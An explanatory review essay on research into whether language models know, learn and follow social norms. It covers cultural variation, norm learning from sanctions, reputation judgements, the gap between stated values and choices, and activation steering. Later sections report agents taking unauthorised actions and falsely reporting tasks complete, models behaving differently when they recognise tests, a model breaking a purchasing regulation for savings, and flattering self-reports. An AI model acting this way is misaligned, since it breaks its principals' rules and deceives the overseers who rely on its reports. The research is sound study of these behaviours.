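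The models often made the same mistakes. Three of the four in the 2025 study rated reading in church much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymn books. All four were too harsh on mumbling at the cinema, which is arguably more polite than talking normally there. When one model was too strict or too lenient about a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. This would be expected if the models had learned from much the same text.

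The United States is also a society that people write about a great deal. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, therefore turned to a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average, and calculated a ratio for every scenario:

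compression = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey averages across societies)

A model that gave every society the same rating would score 0, and one that made societies differ as much as they really do would score 1. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so they understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33.

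The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences over what is vulgar. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States. Some of the mismatch may come from the survey, whose participants were mostly students, not a representative sample, but comparing the models with the students alone made almost no difference.

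So anyone who claims that models know social norms needs to specify whose norms. Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

### Using a norm to understand a request

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use norms to work out which object a speaker means. Suppose somebody in a shared kitchen asks for "the mug", and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. She presumably wants the clean one if she is serving drinks, but a dirty one if she is washing up. The researchers wrote 120 such scenes, showed them to 210 people, and kept the 51 in which the object that fit the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 variations by swapping objects and settings.

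Twelve models, most of them small, picked the expected object about 44 per cent of the time on average. When Abrams and colleagues added a list of the norms to the prompt, the average rose to about 71 per cent, and GPT-4.1 went from 60 per cent to nearly 100. The researchers conclude that the models do not know unstated norms well but can follow norms when these are stated.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong, because people also found the scenes hard. In the 51 scenes the researchers kept, participants picked only the expected object in half of their answers and picked it along with other objects in about another third. Eleven of the models scored between 39 and 69 per cent on the same scenes. The comparison is rough because participants could tick several objects, but it gives little reason to think the models were much worse than a typical person.

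There is also a simpler explanation for the improvement. GPT-4.1 surely knows that people don't serve drinks in dirty mugs, so the list may have helped by revealing that the answer was supposed to depend on cleanliness, not on who owned the mug or which one was nearest. In that case, the model had originally failed to apply a norm it already knew. Either way, a model that picks the right mug after reading the rule is following an instruction. To study whether a model can learn a norm for itself, researchers have to leave the rule unstated and make sure the model hasn't read about it before.

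### Learning an unfamiliar norm from sanctions

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment with both features to measure normative competence, here meaning skill at picking up a group's norms. Two agents running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, formed a group that discussed difficult exam questions. In each round, every agent read the others' answers and reasoning, then revised its own. A newcomer running on Google's much weaker Gemma-3 4B could improve its answers by joining in.

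However, the group had a norm that the newcomer didn't know. Each of the 48 versions of the experiment used a different norm. For example, a message might have to include a smiley, have exactly three paragraphs, end with "(end)", or use the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched the two members talk to each other at first, then took part more and more over the 50 questions. It had to learn the norm from their messages and from the replies it got when it broke the norm.

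The norms were arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't recall them from its training data, which couldn't have shown that this group insists on the invented word "drendal". Arbitrary norms are also realistic, since people enforce many of them, such as dress codes and greetings. However, a newcomer could follow some of the norms by accident, because they match what chatbots do anyway. The norm with the highest compliance, at 66 per cent, was writing at least three paragraphs. The invented words are a better test because no model would write "drendal" by chance.

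In the simplest version, the researchers gave the newcomer only a memory: its prompt included the messages it had sent and the replies it had received in its last ten debates. It rarely complied, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent. A newcomer running on Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, also mostly failed with the same kind of memory.

This failure is less striking than it looks, because the prompt didn't mention that the group had a norm. The newcomer was only told to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others were unwilling to engage. This is fair in one respect, since a new colleague doesn't get a list of norms either. But she does know that groups have norms and that an awkward silence may mean she has broken one. We can't tell from this result whether the newcomer failed to suspect a norm or failed to work out what it was. Adding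 a sentence to the prompt saying that the group has a norm would separate the two possibilities.

Wynn and colleagues instead gave the newcomer what they call a normative module. This is a separate call to a language model, sometimes a stronger one, that edits the newcomer's draft before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit reads transcripts of the group's conversations and rewrites the draft to match their patterns.
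- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule and then edits the draft to fit it.
- Contrastive compares the members' conversations with messages from the newcomer that met with silence, and infers the rule from the differences.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it.

The modules raised compliance considerably, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable, averaging 61 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano, and 63 per cent with the larger Gemma 4 31B. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was easiest, at about 61 per cent across the modules. Using a word an exact number of times was much harder, at 17 per cent. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required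 it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent. The two rules are identical apart from the word, so the model can't have had a general ability to follow rules about how to begin a message.

Wynn and colleagues take these results to show that a newcomer needs a dedicated mechanism for learning norms. But the modules also came with hints. The prompt for Infer + Edit explained that some agents follow a criterion and give unhelpful responses when others don't, which the newcomer with only a memory was not told. Other instructions conflicted with some of the norms. The Theory of Mind prompts stated that differences in length were not the norm, although two of the 48 norms set a maximum length. The Contrastive module had to produce plain text without special characters, although many norms required an emoji or a symbol. Part of the unevenness in the results therefore probably comes from the prompts.

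Another reason the success of Direct Edit is harder to count as normative competence is that its prompt doesn't mention norms or sanctions. It only instructs the model to make the draft consistent with the transcripts. The resulting messages conform to the norms, but the module would have produced much the same ones if the members had never enforced anything.

### Copying habits along with the norm

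To see whether newcomers could tell a norm from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that the group didn't enforce. For example, one member might always include a star or the word "side". A newcomer with normative competence should adopt only what the group enforces.

The newcomers mostly copied both the norm and the habits that were not part of it. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified it, but wrongly listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements too. In general, the better a system complied with the norm, the more of these habits it copied. The modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat fewer, but still copied some.

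Copying everything can be a sensible policy. A new employee who doesn't know whether ties are compulsory loses little by wearing one every day, though she never finds out whether she has to. A newcomer that includes all four markers gets its replies, and adding a star has no downside. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening every answer with a Shakespearean sonnet. A system that had learned which behaviors the group enforced would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm.

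Instead, accuracy and compliance both fell sharply in nearly all versions. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model Wynn and colleagues used in the modules. They conclude that the systems kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. They infer this mainly from the fall, which was steepest for the systems that had copied most before. Counting how many newcomers wrote sonnets would provide better evidence.

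Children also copy useless actions, a tendency that psychologists call over-imitation. If an adult taps a box before opening it, a child may tap it too, even though tapping does nothing. Wynn and colleagues favour the explanation that children assume they are supposed to tap the box, rather than that they misunderstand how it works. Over-imitation would then be a sign of normative competence, because the child expects adults to have rules and reasonably guesses that tapping is one of them. They cite a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied useless actions more selectively when doing so had a material cost. The models showed no such selectivity, which is the main reason Wynn and colleagues deny that the models have normative competence.

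The comparison is suggestive, but the children and the models had very different tasks. A child watches an adult handle an object and decides what to do. Direct Edit is instructed to match the patterns in some transcripts, so if those contain sonnets, it is following instructions when it adds one. The other three modules provide better evidence because their prompts ask for the norm itself. Nobody has run the same experiment on people. An adult who repeatedly got "No response." might take a long time to guess that she had to use the word "true" exactly twice, and we don't know how many of the members' habits she would pick up in the meantime.

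### How much the small newcomer matters

The results partly reflect the weakness of Gemma-3 4B, a small model that is weak by the standards of 2026. But in the versions with a module, Gemma only wrote the draft, and another model usually worked out the norm and did the editing, so Gemma's weakness can't explain why the module's description of a norm included a star and "velmish". The memory-only newcomer also failed when it ran on Claude Sonnet, which suggests that the problem isn't only Gemma.

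But compliance depended heavily on the model inside the module. It averaged about 35 per cent with GPT-5 nano, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 69 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues write that the gap in normative competence is not merely a result of insufficient prompting or scale, but their figures leave open the possibility that larger models would close much of the gap in learning a single norm. Their case is stronger for copying, because systems that complied better also copied more, and a larger model may just be a better mimic. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with a leading model that is told only that groups have norms.

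### Agents that punish and agents that agree

Researchers were studying how norms persist among artificial agents before language models could serve as the agents. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to gather berries in a simple computer game. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so late that the agents struggled to connect it to the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished whoever ate it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved results further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules.

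These agents weren't trained on text, so they can't have been reproducing human norms learned from it. The results show that sanctions alone can teach an agent to comply, at least over very long training. But Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and built rewards for punishing into the game, so the agents didn't invent a norm or start enforcing one without being rewarded for it.

Groups of language models can develop shared behaviour without anybody choosing it for them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up agents from a group. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a list, gaining points if they picked the same one and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Some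 groups favoured particular names even though the agents showed no such preference individually, and a small minority that stuck to a different name could bring the rest over to it.

Such a shared name is a convention, but not yet a norm. Every agent wants to match its partner, so once a name is common, each agent does best by using it, and the convention needs no enforcement. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires conflicting interests, which the agents in this game don't have. The name isn't a norm as Leibo and colleagues define it either, because an agent that picks an unusual name loses points for failing to match, not because its partner disapproves.

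A convention can turn into a norm. People may once have kept to one side of the road only to avoid collisions, but drivers on the wrong side now get honked at and fined. Researchers could look for a similar change in the naming game by giving one agent an extra reward for using a different name. If the others began to penalise that agent, even when doing so lowered their own rewards, the group would have something much closer to a norm.

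### How models judge helpers and defectors

People often enforce norms by damaging someone's reputation. Theorists study this with a game in which a donor can help a recipient or refuse, and observers then decide whether the donor deserves a good reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models played the observer, and identifies the rule each model applied.

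Apart from Llama 2 7B, which is old and small, the models generally agreed that helping a recipient with a good reputation was good and refusing was bad. The table shows four rules from the theoretical literature that agree on these judgments but differ about recipients with a bad reputation.

| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
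| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on the donor's action. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) calls the other rules second-order norms because they also depend on the recipient's reputation. Most of the models approved of helping a recipient with a bad reputation, which fits image scoring and simple standing, but they disagreed about donors who refused.

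This disagreement matters because refusing to help is the only punishment in the game. According to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the rules that theorists have found best at supporting cooperation all allow "justified punishment", meaning that donors with a good reputation keep it when they refuse to help someone with a bad one. If an observer condemns every refusal, anyone who refuses to help a free rider loses their good reputation, so people have a reason to keep helping free riders. The 2025 experiment found that such differences between models could substantially affect how much people cooperate, and that prompts, especially those that stated a goal, could change a model's rule.

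*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports similar leniency in two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged players in a three-person game, given only the basic facts about each action and the players' reputations. Their tolerant approach to cooperation can't always be stable, because in some cases it is too lenient towards defectors.

A rule extracted in this way compactly describes a model's verdicts and supports a behavioural claim about how the model judges. It doesn't show that the model would enforce the rule, because the model loses nothing by giving a verdict. And since a prompt can replace one rule with another, it is doubtful that either is a settled standard of the model's own.

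### Which of these results can tell following from conforming

An experiment is useful here if a norm-follower would behave differently from an agent that complies for another reason. Predicting ratings can't show this difference because the model never has to comply with anything. The naming game can't either, because an agent that only tried to maximize points would behave the same way. Picking the right mug shows that a model's choice depends on the situation, but a model that was just good at guessing what people want would pick the same mug.

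The berry game comes closer, since the agents were better at avoiding the poisonous berry when others punished eating it. However, agents can learn to avoid punishment without recognising what a group expects. The test of wasteful habits in *Reading the Room* is the clearest. In that test, a mimic and a norm-follower both include the lightning bolt, but only the mimic wastes half its message on a sonnet. The systems that Wynn and colleagues tested behaved much more like mimics.

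The researchers suggest that a competent newcomer would need to ask whether the group would still have ignored a message if one feature had been different. It could leave out the star in one round and the lightning bolt in the next, and see which omission makes the group ignore its message again. In a further test, the group could drop its norm after the newcomer has learned it. If members stopped using the lightning bolt and answered every message, a newcomer that was following the norm should soon stop using it too, while one that had only picked up a habit might continue for much longer.

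## What models say about norms and how they act in use

One way to test whether a model follows norms is to teach a newcomer a group's norm and then have the group drop it, but this is laborious. Asking the model, or looking at what it already does for its users, would be much quicker.

### Why a model's word counts for little

If you ask a chatbot whether it values fairness, it will very probably say yes. That answer is evidence that it does only if a model that didn't value fairness would be less likely to say yes, and there is little reason to think so. In the text that models learn from, many people say they value fairness and few say they don't, and the raters who judge models' answers presumably prefer an assistant that says it does too. Both stages of training therefore favour that answer, whether or not the model would act fairly with $10.

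Later training changes how models describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after this training, and the trained models described themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The researchers then checked whether the self-descriptions of twelve trained assistants predicted their behaviour in tasks from psychology. One task tested whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagrees. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction expected from research on people, about what chance would produce, though the figure for the largest Qwen model was 82 per cent. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how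 often it gave way to the user.

A questionnaire written for people may just be a poor way to question models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior. They used nine evaluations and twelve model versions, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user disputed it. They compared the measured rates with the model's predictions, using a correlation that would be 1 for perfect tracking and 0 for none.

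The correlation between models' self-reports and their behaviour was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' self-reports predicted it better (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, learned from text, rather than a view of their own tendencies. They point out that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of those tendencies.

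Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. Models given only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

An AI agent's promise to follow a rule can be useless for predicting when it will break the rule, even if it usually keeps the promise. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models said in every run that they were strongly committed to complying, then broke the rule under pressure in 6.2, 2.9 and 5.5 per cent of runs respectively. Because the agents made this promise in every run, it could not be used to identify the runs in which they would break the rule.

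### Comparing stated values with choices

Other researchers compare what a model says it values with what it chooses in particular cases. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions about which of two values, such as truthfulness and care, matters more. They used the answers to rank 16 values, then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Another language model had labelled each option with the values it supports, so the researchers could rank the values again from the models' choices.

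The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for rankings without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. GPT-4o scored −0.115 and Claude −0.318, so their stated priorities did not predict their choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but their choices put it first. That 13-place difference lowers ρ by 6 × 169/4,080, or about 0.25, so privacy accounts for a good part of the mismatch but not most of it.

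However, this study compares general statements with specific ones, because the choices models make in it are also only words. A model that picks "report the truth" in a dilemma hasn't reported anything. People are also often inconsistent between their general and specific statements.

The mismatch also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models but let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". When models could decline to choose between abstract values, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few choices remained. In the abstract comparisons, models declined to choose in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. So at least part of the mismatch comes from forcing models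 to rank things they don't consistently rank. Similarly, a person who says it depends whether truthfulness or care matters more doesn't contradict herself if she later tells a kind lie.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, used a test closer to the fairness games. He gave 24 models 17 choices between helping themselves and helping others, including whether to split $10 evenly or keep it all. The models chose the generous option 65.6 per cent of the time but scored 77.5 per cent on a questionnaire about their own altruism. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

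The two percentages measure different things. The second, 77.5 per cent, is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted by (5.65 − 1)/6. It reflects how strongly the models agreed that helping others matters, not how often they expected to help in these scenarios. The correlation between claimed altruism and generous choices is more informative, but at 0.36 it is not statistically significant with 24 models, so whether the two are related remains open. The prompts also had the models advise a friend, so their choices were recommendations about somebody else's money.

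Andric's pilot study may be more relevant to fairness than the main one. It offered a balanced option as well as the selfish and generous ones, and every model chose the balanced one every time. That could reflect a preference for fairness, or just a habit of giving the least controversial answer.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decided

A model's written reasoning is also text it generates, so it may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer, even if it seems more revealing than a questionnaire. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. If the prompt affects the answer directly instead, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps can sound plausible without having led to the answer.

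Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models rely on such hints, they acknowledge it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

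*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, but that models can also keep writing long after they have reached an answer. This suggests that written reasoning is more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a decision about whether to accept $2. A model doesn't need several steps to refuse a low offer, so it could easily decide first and write its paragraph about fairness afterwards.

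Writing out reasons doesn't reliably bring a model's conduct closer to its stated values either. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which somebody wants advice. They asked models which of ten basic values the advice should encourage, then had them reply directly or after four steps of reasoning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's stated values and random labels score about 0.3, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it. Two smaller models, tested on a tenth of the situations, also scored lower after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher.

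GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power and achievement that were then missing from its advice. Rakshit and colleagues treat this as a failure, but it needn't be one, because a good adviser may consider how a decision would affect someone's career and then decide that the career isn't the main concern.

### When a model recognises a test

AI researchers worry that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem they call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. Researchers usually detect it from remarks in a model's written reasoning, so a low figure could also mean that the model recognised tests without mentioning it.

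A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To measure whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers would need pairs of situations that pose the same choice but differ in how much they resemble a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect evaluation awareness. In their agent evaluations, some of the leading models almost never misbehaved, which could be because the models are disposed to behave well or because they recognised the test.

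This problem especially affects the fairness games, because an offer of $2 out of $10 from an anonymous proposer looks more like an experiment than most prompts do. If a model is fair only when it recognises an experiment, its choices show only how it behaves in experiments. It might still be following a norm in a limited sense, since Bicchieri allows that some people comply only when they expect others to punish them if they break the norm. But it would lack the robust disposition that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require for acting from a principle.

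### Values and norms in conversation

Ordinary conversations largely avoid this problem, because most users aren't testing anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models in one week of February 2025. They removed those mainly about facts, leaving 308,210, and had Claude models label the values expressed in each. The labels included 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent).

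These labels describe what Claude's replies expressed, not what produced those replies. The labelling instructions counted a value as Claude's if Claude helped a user pursue it, so a polished cover letter might count as "professionalism" when Claude was only doing what the user wanted. Claude also expressed the same value as the user in about 20 per cent of the supportive exchanges in which the user had stated one, which could be tact or flattery.

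Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations. These are probably the most informative cases, because Claude didn't just go along with the request. Most involved requests likely to break Anthropic's usage policy, and Claude's replies stressed values such as ethical boundaries and harm prevention. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse many such requests, so a refusal could come from a general concern about harm or from a narrower habit of declining certain topics.

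Huang and colleagues accept that conversations can't fully reveal underlying values, and that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies. The study gives good evidence of the values Claude expresses in everyday use, which no money game can do. But it has no comparison with human assistants doing the same work, so it doesn't give good evidence of whether people would have expressed the same values in Claude's place.

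The study also did not check the replies against particular norms. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Cultural Compass*. They distinguish norms that apply only between people, such as when to arrive at a party, from those that also apply between a person and an AI system, such as not bringing up someone's wealth uninvited. For each norm, they generated 40 prompts, some of which encouraged violating it, and collected models' replies. One language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second judged whether the reply violated them.

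Violation rates were 16 to 23 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash, 11 to 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 4 to 7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models did better on norms from Western countries such as the United States than on norms from China or South Korea. For norms between people, naming the country lowered Gemini's rate from 22 to 16 per cent, but GPT-4o's stayed at 15 per cent and Claude's rose from 4 to 7. If the models had merely been unsure which country's norms applied, naming the country should have helped all three.

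This method can compare models on the same prompts, and it allows much freer replies than a multiple-choice test. It can't measure how often real users encounter violations, because real users didn't write the prompts. Cheng and colleagues also hadn't yet had human experts check the language models' judgments, so the exact rates are uncertain. A violation may have several causes. For example, a model that gives rude advice may know the norm but be following the user's request for bluntness.

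### Why an agent breaks a rule

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things they weren't authorised to do. Whether this shows that such agents don't follow norms depends on why they did it.

Suppose a new employee reads a confidential personnel file. She may not know that personnel records are confidential, which is ignorance of the norm. She may know the norm but not realise that this file is a personnel record, which is a failure to apply it. Or she may know the file is off limits but want the information more than she wants to comply, which is a competing aim. In the last case, she might still follow the norm on most days, since people sometimes break norms they accept.

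An agent's own account is a poor way to decide between these explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which several agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. A better method is to change the situation and see which change stops the breach. Stating the norm should stop a breach caused by ignorance, pointing out that the norm covers the case should stop one caused by a failure to apply it, and removing the temptation should stop one caused by a competing aim.

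Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran a controlled experiment in which twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Each was told to keep costs down and given a list of five vendors of toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The researchers varied how they described a regulation about certified vendors, what penalty it carried and what managers or colleagues said. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across models.

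The model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, so the violations rarely happened because the model had missed it. But some of these cases can hardly be called violations, because one wording described the regulation as "not mandatory" and another, as the paper quotes it, said only that a regulation covered such purchases.

The clearest evidence comes from the version that plainly required certified vendors. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt mentioned no penalty, even though compliance cost an extra $2,400. It could therefore apply the rule. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini complied only 34 per cent of the time, while five of the twelve models still complied every time. The fine only equalled the saving from buying the cheapest toner, so even an agent certain to be caught had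 no net financial reason to comply. The competing aim of saving money seems the best explanation for Gemini's change.

People sometimes react to fines in the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), cited by Okamoto and colleagues, found that parents were late to pick up their children more often after daycares introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late. Gemini may also have treated the regulation's fine as a price, though not necessarily for the parents' reasons. Business writers often treat a small fine as one more cost, and a model trained on their writing could have learned to do the same.

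## Evidence from inside the models

The purchasing experiment suggests that Gemini 3 Flash broke the regulation because of a competing aim, but the only evidence is that certain changes to the prompt changed its choice. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also read and alter the activations behind a choice. Such work is most relevant to the functional claim, which is about internal states. It can also reveal that a humanlike choice depends on something much narrower than the trait.

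### How researchers look for a trait in a network

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every word fragment. We can treat each list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two lists as a direction in that space.

Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used this idea to study how Llama plays the dictator game. They began with a contrast. They gave the model two prompts that differed in a single word, which made it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, and asked how much of $100 it would give to another player. Then they subtracted the activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other:

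v = h(generous) − h(selfish)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is the direction from the selfish prompt to the generous one.

This difference combines everything that the two words change, so the researchers broke it down with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, which contains about 8.4 million features for this Llama model. People can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely. Zhang and colleagues scored each feature by how much of v lay along it, then repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with other sums of money and other words, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept 2,048 features that consistently separated the two characters.

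A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without changing it. The next step was therefore to intervene. In activation patching, the researchers run the selfish prompt but overwrite the chosen features with the values they had under the generous prompt, or the reverse. In steering, they use a prompt that mentions neither character and add a direction to the activations:

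h′ = h + k·s

Here, s combines the differences in the chosen features, and k is the steering strength. Setting k to 0 leaves the model unchanged, a positive k pushes it towards the generous pattern, and a negative k pushes it towards the selfish one.

Finally, the researchers apply the same intervention to other tasks that should involve the trait, and to control tasks that should not. They need the other tasks to rule out that the intervention only changes answers to one question, and the controls to rule out that it disturbs answers to every question. These tests matter more because nobody fully understands why steering works, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges.

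### Altruism features in a small Llama model

With the neutral prompt, Llama gave away 46.4 per cent on average. The generous character gave 49.1 per cent and the selfish one 22.1 per cent. People in the dictator game give about 28 per cent on average, so the selfish character was closer to the human average than Llama was with the neutral prompt.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the selected features by the other tasks that activated them. Some were more active in tasks that take several steps, such as school mathematics problems. Others were more active in quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. When the researchers gave the features linked to the deliberative tasks their "selfish" values under the generous prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change lowered giving by 1.0 point for the features linked to quick judgements, and by 0.6 for an equally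 large random sample of the remaining selected features. Giving differs by 27 points between the two characters, so swapping the values of about 300 features produced more than a third of the gap.

Steering also changed Llama's choices in other games. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. Llama invested 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with k at 1, and 2.8 per cent with k at −1. Positive steering also raised its contributions to a shared pot, its offers in the ultimatum game, and the smallest offer it would accept as responder.

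As a control, the researchers steered the model while it solved three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the ball's price. Steering hardly changed the answers, so it doesn't seem to disturb all numerical answers.

These results are much stronger evidence than a list of humanlike choices, because one intervention changed both the offers that Llama made and the offers it would accept. A functional claim about fairness requires this kind of evidence, though it also requires more. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the same intervention makes the model more willing to punish someone who treats a third person unfairly.

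### Generosity, equality or a larger number

Steering towards generosity made the model demand more as a responder, which is odd because a generous person makes large offers but usually accepts small ones. The result fits a preference for equality better, since somebody who insists on equal shares also refuses small offers. A third possibility is that the steering direction just makes middling numbers such as 50 more likely than small ones such as 0. The table shows what each explanation would predict if positive steering starts from a fairly selfish baseline.

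| What the model has to state | Direction for generosity | Direction for equal shares | Direction for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it gives | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The least it would accept | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| How much it keeps | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Zhang and colleagues' published prompts for their social games required the model to state either how much it would give, send or contribute, or the least it would accept. The more generous or fair-minded answer was usually the larger number. In these prompts, the researchers never asked how much the model would keep, a question that would separate the third explanation from the other two.

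That explanation is plausible. The researchers counted a feature as related to fairness if any of the ten word fragments it promoted most was on a list that included "split", "equal", "middle", "40", "50" and "60". One of their examples mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle", words that often have nothing to do with fairness. The features with the largest effect were those linked to tasks such as mathematics problems, and some may simply help the model handle numbers.

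The puzzles are a weak control because each has one right answer, which the model might still give even if steering pushed it towards larger numbers. A better control would be to have the model divide $100 between today and next year, since many answers are reasonable and nobody else is involved. Zhang and colleagues steered the model in a similar task, but they treated it as a test of related preferences and gave no figures for the result in their text.

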